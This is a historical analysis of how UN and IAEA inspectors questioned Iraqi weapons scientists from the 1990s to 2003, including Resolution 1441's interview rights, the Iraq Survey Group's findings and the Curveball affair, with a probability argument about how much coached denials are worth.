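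Tucker identifies three problems with the claim that the growth media were for hospitals. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year, so the 1988 imports alone would have lasted them nearly two centuries. Most of the imported types were not ones that hospitals use for diagnosis, but they were suitable for growing anthrax. Growth media also spoil soon after opening, so hospitals buy them in packages of a kilogram or less, whereas Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

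The invoices showed a gap that could have had many explanations, including bad bookkeeping. By asking about it, UNSCOM got Iraq to commit to one explanation, which specified the missing material's purpose, destination and fate. The inspectors could then check the stated purpose against hospital consumption and package sizes. This commitment seems to be the main thing that questioning added to the paper trail, and it did not require anyone to tell the truth. Tucker thinks that earlier success had made the Iraqis careless about their cover stories. Better-prepared officials might have claimed to have lost track of the material, which would have been much harder to disprove.

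On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological programme. The evidence on growth media had made denial very difficult, but Iraq also hoped to gain by confessing. According to the United Nations (1995), Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told UNSCOM around that time that Iraq would make the "necessary sacrifices" as long as they seemed likely to lead to a favourable report to the Council and a return to normal relations with the world. The scientists' account changed because their government decided that the old story was doing more harm than good and let them say more, not because Taha and her colleagues broke down under questioning.

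Even then, Iraq falsely denied having loaded the agents into weapons. It dropped that claim only after Kamel defected the following month and large quantities of documents came out. In its closing report, *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. The commission had to withdraw favourable conclusions it had already given the Council, because it had generally reached them by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

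### Jaffar and the nuclear programme

The nuclear inspectors were more successful at obtaining documents, which changed what they could learn from people. Iraq first claimed that it had no nuclear work beyond what the IAEA already monitored, and described its large uranium-enrichment plant at Tarmiya as a site for testing transformers. An informant helped the inspectors recognise some huge disc-shaped magnets, which had puzzled American analysts, as parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes by weight. In June 1991 a team chased trucks carrying calutrons out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

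Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, a British-trained physicist, was the inspectors' most important nuclear witness. He admitted the enrichment work after they had seen the equipment, but repeatedly denied that Iraq had a programme to build a weapon. Papers seized in September 1991 showed that it did and that he had been in charge of it, which questioning had failed to get him to admit. With the staff records and design reports, the inspectors could ask him and his colleagues about specific projects and people, and the Iraqis could no longer rely on flat denials.

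By October 1997 the IAEA reported that it had a coherent picture of the programme. It had found no sign that Iraq had made a bomb or still had the means to produce a meaningful amount of material for one. The biological inspectors never got that far. They had seized no comparable archive in 1991, so Taha could keep up a false account for four years, while Jaffar had managed only a few months. The comparison is imperfect because an enrichment plant is also much harder to disguise than a fermenter. Documents did not make the nuclear witnesses fully honest. Iraq concealed until 1995 that it had started a crash effort in 1990 to make one bomb from its reactor fuel.

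Dillon writes that in 1998 the IAEA still expected full monitoring to involve about 100 interviews with key personnel a year, alongside 500 site inspections.

### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

Until 2003 most outsiders thought Iraq was obstructing inspectors because it was hiding weapons. They were right about the early years. According to UNSCOM's closing report, Iraq acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep substantial prohibited weapons and capabilities. But after the American-led invasion of 2003, searchers found no stockpiles of the kind Washington had described, so the obstruction of the later 1990s needed another explanation.

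The most common explanation is "deterrence by doubt". On this view Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had given up the weapons but wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to suspect that he still had them. A full accounting would have removed that suspicion. But Iraq kept telling the inspectors that it had nothing left, and in August 1998 it demanded that UNSCOM certify this. Saddam may have hoped to satisfy the Security Council while leaving Tehran unsure, but that would have been very difficult, because certification would also have reassured Iran.

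The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, whose sources include captured Iraqi records and interviews with former inspectors, has proposed a different motive. He argues that in the late 1990s Saddam was protecting the organisations that kept him alive and in power. These were some of the same security and intelligence services that had hidden the weapons in 1991. To investigate how the weapons had been hidden, UNSCOM had to ask about the services' staff, bases, communications and convoys. The inspectors wanted this information as evidence about missiles, but Saddam saw it as information that could help someone kill him or stage a coup. American officials later acknowledged that the United States had collected intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM.

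The sites that Iraq tried hardest to keep inspectors out of fit this account reasonably well. In June 1996 it declared five bases of the Republican Guard, Saddam's elite troops, off limits for national security reasons, but it relented later that month. If the account is right, the witnesses who worried Saddam most would have been people such as drivers and guards from these units, who might know a great deal about how he travelled even if they knew little about anthrax.

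Koblentz's argument is about the late 1990s, and it doesn't explain why Taha spent four years describing a weapons programme as defensive research. An effort to hide weapons explains that much better. Sanctions probably mattered as well. Dillon says that Iraq's motivation to cooperate was "shattered" by the statement that sanctions would stay for as long as Saddam did, whatever Iraq disclosed. If candour could not end the sanctions, each interview carried risks for Iraq and offered it no benefit. Iraq probably obstructed inspectors at first to keep weapons and later mainly to protect the regime, with less and less reason to stop.

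Baker and colleagues describe a presumption that a state refusing to cooperate is hiding a real violation. In Iraq, that presumption would have been correct in 1993, but by 1998 it would have led inspectors to expect stockpiles that were mostly gone. A treaty can still punish the refusal, but it should not use the refusal to estimate what the state has hidden.

### What remained open in 1998

In 1996, Tucker listed questioning key managers and technicians among the effective ways to investigate a secret weapons programme. But in its closing report UNSCOM called documents "the best hope for revealing the full picture", and after 1995 it concentrated on documents and physical remains.

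The two judgments can be reconciled because they concern different tasks. Tucker was describing how UNSCOM exposed a false story, which a single contradiction can do. By 1998 the inspectors needed to confirm a claim that might have been true, that Iraq had secretly destroyed its remaining weapons in 1991. The men who carried out the destruction had given false accounts so often that nobody could accept their word without records or wreckage to support it.

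Where wreckage existed, it often contradicted Iraqi accounts. Iraq said it had destroyed 15 biological missile warheads at one time, but the remains at the site indicated otherwise. It also never disclosed where it had hidden at least half of its chemical and biological warheads just before destroying them. It admitted making 3.9 tonnes of the nerve agent VX but denied putting any into weapons, and three laboratories then found chemical traces on warhead fragments that conflicted with its account. UNSCOM still asked for more technical meetings with Iraqi specialists about VX, but it wanted documents to bring to those meetings.

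Iraq's biological programme was the least well accounted for. In September 1997 Iraq submitted its fifth supposedly complete declaration on the programme. According to UNSCOM, an international panel of experts unanimously found it incomplete, inadequate and technically flawed. The commission could not compare what Iraq had made with what it had destroyed, because it trusted neither figure. The 17 tons of growth media were still missing when UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998.

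## Resolution 1441 and interviews in private and abroad, 2002 to 2003

After UNSCOM left in December 1998, UN inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years. The Security Council sent them back with resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. The resolution set terms for interviews that earlier resolutions had left open, and it gave inspectors a right to the names of weapons staff. Together, these were probably the strongest rights over people that arms inspectors have ever held. UNMOVIC and the IAEA had just under 16 weeks to use them, from 27 November 2002 until they left on 18 March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion.

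### What the resolution said about people

The interview right is in paragraph 5 of the resolution, which the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) prints in full. Its first clause obliged Iraq to give "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to all officials "and other persons" whom the inspectors wished to interview. The 1997 resolution had covered only people under the Iraqi government's authority, but the new wording covered anyone, including a retired engineer or a private trader.

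In 1997 the Council demanded "unconditional" access to people. Resolution 1441 used the word for access to buildings but not in its interview clause, an omission that may have been accidental. Even so, most of the interviews that later failed did so because the witness set a condition.

The next clause let the inspectors choose the "mode or location" of an interview, so Iraq could no longer insist on holding interviews in its own offices. The resolution does not define "mode", which presumably covers recording, interpreters and the number of people in the room.

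The inspectors could also, at their discretion, hold interviews outside Iraq and "facilitate the travel" of witnesses and their family members. The resolution gave the inspectors few means to do this. It did not specify which relatives counted as family, which country would admit them or what would happen to them afterwards.

Paragraph 5 of Resolution 1441 gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA "sole discretion" to decide whether Iraqi officials could attend interviews.

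All these duties fell on Iraq and none on the witness, so Iraq could still present a refusal as the scientist's own choice.

Paragraph 7 gave inspectors the right to the names of everyone who worked, or had ever worked, on Iraq's banned weapons and missile programmes or in the facilities that served them. Iraq said it had ended these programmes years earlier, so a list of only current staff would have been nearly useless. The clause did not require Iraq to give people's roles or workplaces, and the Council set no deadline for the names, although it gave Iraq 30 days to declare the programmes themselves.

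The resolution also made binding a letter that Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, had sent to an Iraqi general on 8 October. The letter had already stated that inspectors could interview anyone in Iraq and choose the mode and location. It also stated that Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, the agency that dealt with the inspectors, would supply escorts to help them communicate with the people they wanted to interview. This was practical because the inspectors needed help to find people, but it meant that the government would usually learn whom they wanted to see before the interview took place.

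### The American and British draft

The United States and Britain had circulated a tougher draft in October, though they never formally tabled it. CASI, a Cambridge group that campaigned against the sanctions on Iraq, published the text. In the draft, interviews "shall occur" without Iraqi observers. This sounds stronger than the adopted wording, but it would have prevented inspectors from accepting an observer when the alternative was no interview at all. The IAEA later accepted several interviews with an observer present.

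The draft also gave privileges to the Council's five permanent members. Any of them could recommend people to interview and the conditions for doing so, receive a report on the results, and ask for a seat on any inspection team. American officials later acknowledged having collected intelligence through UNSCOM, so letting Washington choose interviewees and receive their answers would have given Iraq strong grounds to call the inspectors spies. Under the adopted text, any UN member could make recommendations, and the results went to the whole Council. Governments could still influence the questioning, and Britain planned to give UNMOVIC a list of the ten people it most wanted interviewed.

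The most important difference was the penalty. Under the draft, any failure by Iraq to cooperate fully would have authorised member states to use "all necessary means", the usual UN phrase for military force. In principle, a blocked interview could therefore have been legal grounds for war. The adopted text still called such a failure a "further material breach", but sent the matter back to the Council for assessment. France welcomed the change because it removed what diplomats called automaticity.

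The negotiations improved the inspectors' position on a few points. The draft did not mention the mode or location of interviews, and it asked for the names of personnel "associated" with the programmes but did not specify former staff.

### Iraq's lists of names

In December 2002, UNMOVIC asked Iraq for the names of personnel involved in only some aspects of its weapons and missile programmes. Iraq replied at the end of the month, but according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the reply left out some people Iraq had named in its own earlier declaration. Because Iraq had already named them, the omission looks more like carelessness or reluctance than a plan to conceal particular scientists.

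Inspectors could also check the list against UNSCOM's files. On 27 January Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had supplied about 400 names for its biological, chemical and missile programmes combined. The United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts* (2003) records that UNSCOM had interviewed, or knew from documents and other sources, more than 3,500 people who had worked on these programmes. Some of the people Iraq left out may have had minor jobs, but UNMOVIC had a right to their names too. After Blix raised the matter in Baghdad, Iraq added about 80 names.

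Blix wanted the names because Iraq kept telling him it had no more documents. He argued that if this was true, Iraq should at least find engineers, scientists and managers who could testify about what they had done.

Iraq later extended its list of missile staff and said it was ready to do the same for the other programmes. During February it also sent narrower lists of people who had taken part in the secret destruction of chemical, biological and missile items in 1991. These lists were more useful because the people on them, unlike most people on a general staff list, could answer specific questions about that destruction.

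By the time the inspectors left, Iraq had given UNMOVIC 31 lists, five of which named people who had handled or destroyed banned material. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) gives these figures in its summary of UNMOVIC's report of 30 May 2003. The chemical destruction list alone had 83 names, so Dawn's description of the same material as one list of 31 names cannot be right.

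Iraq gave the IAEA a better list, the closest it came to a full personnel declaration. By 14 February it had supplied more than 300 names with current workplaces, and the final version covered 430 key technical staff from the former nuclear programme. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), which the British Iraq Inquiry quotes, judged that the list covered "the great majority of essential staff".

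The IAEA had asked for less than UNMOVIC, since it wanted the key people from one programme and UNMOVIC wanted everyone from three. The IAEA had also held the nuclear programme's staff records since 1991, so Iraq could expect it to notice a missing name. But UNMOVIC could make a similar check with UNSCOM's files, so the records don't fully explain the difference. Iraq may have been more forthcoming about a programme that the IAEA already understood well and considered finished.

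### From minders to tape recorders

The first interview under the new resolution took place in December 2002. The UN News article *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* reports that an IAEA team visiting Baghdad Technical University asked to see a particular scientist. The inspectors chose an office at random and allowed no cameras or recorders. The scientist agreed to a long interview but asked for an Iraqi witness to be present.

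Much of the questioning that winter was less formal. IAEA inspectors talked to many scientists, managers and technicians at their workplaces during surprise visits, and ElBaradei said this helped them judge whether Iraq's declarations were accurate. UNMOVIC's teams also questioned staff at the sites they inspected. Inspectors had already questioned staff this way in the 1990s. Resolution 1441 added the right to interview them in private, but Iraqis refused private interviews for weeks.

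By 27 January UNMOVIC had asked 11 people for private interviews. All said they would speak only at the monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. Blix and ElBaradei had complained about this in Baghdad on 19 and 20 January, and Iraq had promised to "encourage" people to accept. The promise committed Iraq to little, because it could claim to have encouraged anyone who still refused, and nobody could show otherwise.

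On 25 January an IAEA team visited a man at a facility formerly called Al Jesira in northern Iraq. UN News' *Iraqi personnel decline UN request for private interviews* and the IAEA's statement that day report that officials from Iraq's monitoring directorate travelled in the team's helicopter. UNMOVIC had offered to carry Iraqi escorts in its helicopters because Iraq wanted to send Iraqi ones into the no-fly zones, which the inspectors considered unsafe. The man therefore had to decide whether to speak privately to inspectors who had arrived with his government's officials. He declined, and they interviewed him with one of the officials in the room.

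By the end of January 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 13 people by one count and 16 by another for private interviews, and had held none. In early February one man arrived for his appointment with two witnesses and would not speak without them. Another brought a companion and suggested that the companion stay. UN News' *UN attempts to interview Iraqis, inspections continue* reports that on another day two Iraqis each came to the hotel with someone they insisted on having in the room. If all these people had been deciding for themselves, one or two would probably have agreed to talk alone, which suggests that they were following instructions or shared the same fear.

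Just before Blix and ElBaradei returned to Baghdad for talks on 8 and 9 February, Iraq told UNMOVIC that three people who had refused its terms were now willing to accept them. They gave UNMOVIC its first private interviews. On one day, UNMOVIC inspectors questioned a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for about two and a half, with no Iraqi witness present. The IAEA spoke privately to a chemical engineer the same day, as UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* reports.

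The breakthrough did not last. *UN inspectors continue efforts to interview Iraqi scientists* reports that on 12 February a senior biologist came to his interview with UNMOVIC but did not accept its format. The IAEA had more success that day with a scientist from Iraq's former centrifuge programme.

By 14 February the IAEA had held four private interviews, but all four interviewees had taped them. ElBaradei later told the Council that the early interviewees had insisted on keeping the tapes, so their government could still hear what they had said. In the ten days before 7 March, after the IAEA pressed the issue, two people agreed to private interviews without a tape.

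UNMOVIC took a harder line than the IAEA and cancelled interviews when witnesses set conditions. In March, it called off an interview with a chemical researcher who insisted on a tape recorder. Since 28 February, five private interviews, including this one, had failed over a witness's condition, and nine others had gone ahead. According to UN News' *3 more Iraqi missiles destroyed under UN supervision*, the next witness to accept was a man who had helped to destroy chemical precursors in 1991. UNMOVIC had wanted the February lists to find witnesses like him.

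UNMOVIC's figures show how the number of private interviews changed. The figures for 7 March come from Blix's briefing that day, as published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Blix said that seven of the ten acceptances had come in the previous week, so three had come earlier. The final figures come from the Arms Control Association's summary.

| Date (2003) | Private interviews UNMOVIC had requested | Held or accepted on its terms |
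|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 28 January | 13 or 16 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March | 54 | 14 |

In the final row, some of the 40 requests that did not lead to an interview were refused, but others may still have been waiting for an answer when the inspectors left. The total therefore does not establish a refusal rate of three in four.

The IAEA interviewed 17 people whom it had selected, in places it had chosen. Only two of these interviews were both private and untaped, but the agency said that most of the 17 significantly improved its understanding of Iraq's nuclear capabilities. UNMOVIC's stricter approach gained it more of the private, untaped interviews that both organisations wanted, but it missed dozens of other conversations as a result. The IAEA could compromise because it already had a coherent account of the nuclear programme and could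 check what a witness told it. UNMOVIC had large gaps in its account of the biological programme, so it needed witnesses who would volunteer information it did not have.

Interviewing without a tape also has a disadvantage, since interviewers may disagree about what they heard. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, which looks back on both inspection bodies, says that interviewers who compared notes afterwards had often understood the same answers very differently. Some asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing reply, which did not work. Interpreters who lacked technical knowledge or did not know Iraqi usage added errors. Recordings might have settled such disagreements, but the inspectors' recordings were sometimes unintelligible.

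### The dispute over interviews abroad

A scientist interviewed in Baghdad was still under his government's control afterwards, even if no minder was present and the interview was not taped. The United States therefore put "great weight" on the power to interview people outside Iraq, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Britain agreed that interviews would be a very important source if the inspectors were to uncover secret programmes. The argument is reasonable, because a government can burn its documents and empty a building before inspectors arrive, but the people who did the work will still remember it.

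Blix accepted most of this. At a press conference on 15 November 2002 he said that a big weapons programme would involve many people, and that defectors had been a very important source. He thought most earlier interviews had gone rather well, but that Iraqi representatives had clearly intimidated the witness in quite a number. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003* quotes his main doubt, which was how inspectors could take people abroad if the Iraqi government would not let them go.

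British officials noted that Blix also worried about the legal and practical consequences of taking Iraqis out of the country, perhaps with many relatives, and then "holding them perhaps indefinitely". The Americans admitted that they had not thought through all these points, though they had begun to.

Blix's worry follows from the purpose of the interview, since a scientist who revealed a hidden programme could not safely return. The inspectors would need a country willing to take him in permanently and would in effect be running an asylum scheme, which neither organisation was set up to do. A scientist who revealed nothing might also be in trouble, because his government could not know what he had said.

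Relatives made interviews abroad even harder to arrange. A scientist's wife and children would be exposed to reprisals if they stayed in Iraq, but if they travelled with him, the Iraqi government would have reason to expect a defection and stop them at the border. His parents and siblings could also be at risk, and the resolution set no limit on how many relatives could travel.

Interviews abroad also raised a problem of consent. Inspectors could hardly take a scientist abroad against his will and then treat him as a free witness. But if he could refuse, Iraq could make him refuse. The resolution let inspectors choose the location but did not solve this problem.

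ElBaradei kept open the option of interviews abroad but did not press for it. In January he told the Council that the IAEA was considering them, and on 7 March he said that private interviews might take place outside Iraq. Meanwhile, he was working on terms that would allow interviewees to speak freely.

Iraq did not formally object. At the February talks it repeated its promise to encourage citizens to accept private interviews, which now covered interviews both inside and outside the country. But a similar promise in January had produced no interviews for more than two weeks, and nobody had yet tested the new one by asking a scientist to leave.

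At the end of February UNMOVIC was still working out the practical arrangements for interviews abroad. On 7 March Blix told the Council that it was difficult to rule out undue influence on interviews inside Iraq and that he intended to request interviews abroad shortly. The inspectors left 11 days later. The IAEA reported that it had settled its arrangements before the inspections stopped, but neither organisation interviewed anyone abroad. Nobody can therefore say whether Iraq would have let the scientists leave, or whether they would have said anything different.

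### Whether time or fear was the limit

UNMOVIC held 14 private interviews in the period in which it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. In its account of the lessons learned, it attributes much of its unfinished work to a lack of time. With war apparently close, governments and the press wanted it to follow every lead, and it averaged more than six inspections a day. Its experienced staff had to lead teams in Iraq and also write reports for the Council in New York. UNMOVIC says that with more time, inspectors could have pursued many issues to a conclusion.

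UNMOVIC's count of private interviews begins in January 2003, and for the first month or so nobody accepted the commission's terms. More time under those conditions would only have produced more refusals. Lack of time became the main obstacle only after specialists began to agree.

Fear is harder to assess, because a frightened witness and an obedient one behave in much the same way. A man who insists on keeping a tape of his interview seems to expect somebody to check it, but he may be afraid of that person or may be following instructions. Blix evidently thought fear, or something like it, mattered. In June 2003, after the fall of Saddam's government, he told the Council that witnesses "should no longer be inhibited" from revealing what they knew, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).

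The timing of the acceptances suggests that the government influenced attendance more than the individuals did. Three people changed their minds just before an important visit. Seven more interviews followed in one week, when Iraq seems to have been encouraging witnesses to do without minders and tapes. The threat of war probably helped. The US Congressional Research Service (2003) thought that the threat had strengthened the inspections, but it also reported that most observers considered Iraq's compliance superficial and aimed more at smooth procedures than at substance.

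If Iraq could persuade scientists to give interviews in March 2003, it could probably have done so in December 2002. By waiting to encourage them, it used up most of the time the inspectors had. Iraq was therefore partly responsible for the shortage of time, although the United States and its allies decided when the inspections would end.

The anthrax witnesses whom UNMOVIC never interviewed are the best example of the shortage's effect. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed its stock in 1991, but it had no convincing evidence. In February and March 2003 it dug up the remains of bombs built to carry biological agents. Together with earlier excavations, these accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs it claimed to have destroyed, and liquid from two of them tested positive for anthrax. Digging could confirm that the bombs had existed, but it could not establish how much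 anthrax Iraq had kept in bulk and poured away. UNMOVIC needed to interview the people who had done the pouring. Iraq had at last named some of them, but the inspectors left before they could interview them. Blix said in June that interviews with people on Iraq's late lists "might have provided significant information".

They might also have produced another false account. UNMOVIC's lessons learned record that Iraqi scientists later admitted to having destroyed bulk biological agent at a place Iraq had never declared. They made this admission in 2004 to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion. By then the government they had worked for was gone, and American forces had taken some of Iraq's senior weapons scientists into custody. A few more weeks in 2003 would probably have allowed the inspectors to interview the right people, but those people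 would still have been living under Saddam's government.

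## How far a scientist's testimony can be trusted

Iraq is the best available test of weapons scientists' testimony, because investigators later learned which denials were true. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraqi scientists and officials told UN inspectors that no banned weapons were left. The American and British governments did not believe them. The Iraqis were right on the main point, though many lied about the details.

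### What the Iraq Survey Group learned

The Iraq Survey Group started its search in May 2003, soon after the invasion, and had about 1,600 staff, including Britons and Australians. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, took over its investigation in January 2004. The group interviewed hundreds of Iraqis. Coalition forces held the most senior ones in a special camp at Baghdad airport and left others free as long as they came in for questioning.

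Duelfer writes in *Finding the Truth* that most witnesses who were not in custody were willing to help at first. They began to avoid the group after American officials publicly suggested that weapons technicians might stand trial. As the insurgency grew, they also feared revenge for cooperating. Many strangers also offered the group tips about hidden weapons, but the tips were almost never useful, and many were scams to collect reward money.

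Detainees in Iraq had to attend their interviews, but many of their questioners knew little about weapons. Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005) describes a CIA report that found that "inexperienced and uninformed" interrogators had questioned many of them. Some detainees had dozens of sessions with up to four debriefers and could work out which answers their questioners wanted. Prisoners have reasons to please their captors and protect themselves, and the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* acknowledges that some detainees played down their own roles. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the group still called detainees "a vital primary source of information".

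The group checked what they said by comparing different people's accounts of the same event. It also used a few former UN inspectors as debriefers. One of them, a Briton who had worked on Iraq's missiles for years, could quickly tell when an engineer was hiding the truth. One FBI agent talked to Saddam for several hours a day over several months, and the group checked Saddam's version of events against those of his ministers.

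The most convincing checks came from what Iraqi leaders had told each other. In August 1995, Husam Amin of Iraq's monitoring directorate wrote to Saddam's son Qusay about the secrets that a recent defector might give away. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* (2004), he listed undeclared work on loading germs into weapons, but no surviving weapons. If Iraq had kept a stockpile, Amin would have had reason to mention it in that letter. He confirmed that he had written it, and the group judged it authentic.

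There is also a recording of Saddam talking to his advisers in August 1991, quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based on captured Iraqi records. "I have given them everything," he complained, naming missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He was exaggerating, since Iraq was still hiding documents and had not finished destroying its germ agents, but no inspector was present for him to deceive.

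### True denials with false details

The scientists' central denial was true. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had probably destroyed the rest of its bulk agent. It found no direct evidence of a new biological weapons programme after 1996. Duelfer later wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological agents when American forces reached Baghdad.

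Iraqi staff gave a false account of how they had got rid of the anthrax. Iraq told the UN that they had destroyed all the remaining bulk agent at the Al Hakam plant in July and August 1991, but they had dumped some of it at Radwaniyah, an undeclared location within sight of one of Saddam's main palaces. They said they had kept quiet because they were too frightened to tell the regime what they had poured out near the palace, and because they thought a new story would cause trouble with the UN without changing the totals.

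An inspector who caught the Iraqis lying about how they had destroyed their anthrax would naturally have suspected that Iraq still had it. In *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview in Arms Control Today, Blix said that anthrax was the only case in which UNMOVIC came close to asserting that something remained. He went through the evidence with his scientists, found it less than compelling and did not make the assertion. Blix had also warned against treating "not accounted for" as if it meant "existing". Radwaniyah supports that warning, since people can lie about how they destroyed something even when they did destroy it.

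Honest mistakes caused similar trouble. Mahmud Bilal, who had directed the destruction of Iraq's biological bombs, told the Iraq Survey Group that the declared figure of 157 came from an inaccurate diary kept by an officer at the firing range where the bombs were destroyed. Bilal put the true number at 133 or 134. If he was right, most of the bombs that UNMOVIC could not find had never existed, but the Survey Group could not rule out that the remains of up to 25 were still undiscovered.

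The Iraq Survey Group could not verify some scientists' statements, including a claim by Rihab Taha of Iraq's biological weapons programme that she had destroyed her bacterial seed stocks in early 1992. The group recovered some seed stocks that another official had kept until 2003. It also discovered small laboratories, run by the security services, that UN inspectors had not known about.

### Hussein Kamel's true and false denials

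The defector Amin was worried about was Hussein Kamel, Saddam's weapons chief and son-in-law. On 22 August 1995, two weeks after he fled to Jordan, he talked to UN inspectors for about three hours. UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* records him saying that "nothing remained" of the biological weapons, that he himself had ordered all the chemical weapons destroyed, and that the missiles were gone too. But he also said that Iraq had kept blueprints and missile moulds, and that Saddam's Special Guards were hiding two launchers in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme.

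Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's team on Iraq, tested Kamel with a letter, supposedly addressed to him, that someone had faxed to the agency that spring. Kamel called it a forgery, and Zifferero replied that the IAEA had reached the same conclusion. This was a sensible way to gauge a witness, because Zifferero already had a good idea of the right answer.

Earlier that evening, Zifferero had asked Kamel about the 1990 crash project to make a bomb from reactor fuel. Kamel denied it, although *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports that he had ordered the project himself. He also truthfully denied that Iraq still had weapons, and nothing in the record of the conversation distinguishes that denial from the false one.

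Kamel's false denial spared him an awkward admission, but he gained little from the true one. He had just announced that he would work against Saddam, so a story about hidden weapons would have served him better. That was a reason to take the true denial seriously, though hardly proof that it was true.

The inspectors did not publish what Kamel had told them about the destruction of Iraq's weapons. In early 2003 Newsweek obtained the transcript and reported that the inspectors had kept quiet to bluff Iraq into revealing more. Democracy Now! recounts that the CIA denied the story. By then President George W. Bush and Secretary of State Colin Powell had cited Kamel's defection in speeches as evidence of Iraqi deceit, without mentioning his claim that the weapons were gone.

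The inspectors had better reason to be cautious about Kamel's testimony than the politicians had to leave half of it out. Kamel had run the concealment for years, so the inspectors could not confirm on his word alone that the weapons had been destroyed. Blix pointed out that the documents released after Kamel's defection never led anyone to a hidden weapon.

### Curveball's false story

Kamel's true denial had little effect, but a false account from another Iraqi, a chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", helped to make the case for war. He had sought asylum in Germany, where he told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his account to Washington, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with "high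 confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because of his reports. The CIA formally declared his reporting a fabrication in May 2004.

The Americans had relied on a man they could not question. The Germans refused them direct access, sometimes saying that he spoke no English. An American official who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well and seemed to have a hangover. Later, satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that his trailers were supposed to take. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites, an explanation that could have been used to dismiss any picture of the site that contradicted him.

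The support for his story was weaker than it looked. Three other informants had each supplied one report about mobile production, but American intelligence had already identified one of them as a fabricator, and another later retracted his story. CIA officials also believed that American contractors had built a working copy of the laboratory. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg investigated this and concluded that apparently nobody had produced anything except drawings.

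Some CIA officers doubted the story. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, one described telephoning George Tenet, the agency's director, around midnight to warn him before Powell presented it to the UN. Tenet told investigators that he did not recall such a warning.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group debriefed more than sixty people about mobile laboratories. The supposed participants denied that the programme had existed, and the group found no documents or suitable equipment. It judged that two suspicious trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen. It still could not completely disprove the story, as is usual with claims that something exists somewhere in a large country.

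Curveball and Kamel had both left Iraq, as the United States wanted scientists to do for interviews in 2003. Leaving removed one reason to lie, but not the others. A CIA official noted in December 2002 that Curveball had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement than after he received it. A treaty that offers asylum for useful testimony will therefore tempt some witnesses to fabricate it.

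### Why inspectors could not recognise a true denial

Taha's team gave false denials in the early 1990s, and other Iraqis gave true ones in 2003, often with the same minders and the same fear of saying the wrong thing. A government may coach its scientists even if it has no weapons, because it has other secrets and doesn't want anyone to improvise. Signs of coaching therefore don't show that a denial is false. A scientist may also sincerely deny a programme that nobody told him about. Duelfer thinks even Saddam could not trust what his officials reported about weapons.

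A calculation shows how much coaching reduces the value of denials. Suppose inspectors initially think a secret programme is as likely to exist as not. If it exists, each scientist would deny it with probability 0.95. If it doesn't exist, every scientist would deny it. Let L be the probability of hearing all the denials if the programme exists. By Bayes' rule, which combines a starting estimate with new evidence, inspectors who hear those denials should put the probability that the programme exists at L / (1 + L).

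If ten scientists decide independently what to say, the likelihood ratio L is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60, and the probability that a programme exists falls from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. If the government has coached all ten to give the same answer, their testimony counts as that of one witness, so L is 0.95 and the probability falls only to about 49 per cent.

Interviewing more people helps if they are independent, but slowly. Inspectors would need 58 independent denials to bring the probability below 5 per cent. A thousand coached ones would leave it at 49. It helps much more to make each witness likelier to tell the truth, as long as the government isn't deciding for all of them:

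| Probability that each scientist denies a real programme | After ten independent denials | After ten denials coached as one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 37% | 49% |
| 0.70 | 3% | 41% |

The fall of Saddam's government removed the main source of coaching and much of the fear, so later denials deserved more weight than the same words had before the war. Duelfer relied on this in the Iraq Survey Group's note of March 2005. Given the group's access to the people involved, he thought someone would probably have given a concrete sign of any surviving capability. Kerr reports in *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* that Duelfer made the same argument about rumours that Iraq had moved weapons to Syria, telling an interviewer that "someone would have told something to us".

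The argument is good, though these witnesses were not fully free to speak either. Some feared trial, and many had lied to UNSCOM. But a detainee with a real secret could have hoped to trade it for his release. Associated Press' *CIA's Final Report* (2005) quotes Duelfer as judging that after more than 18 months the questioning of weapons detainees "has been exhausted"; by then, nobody had led the group to a stockpile.

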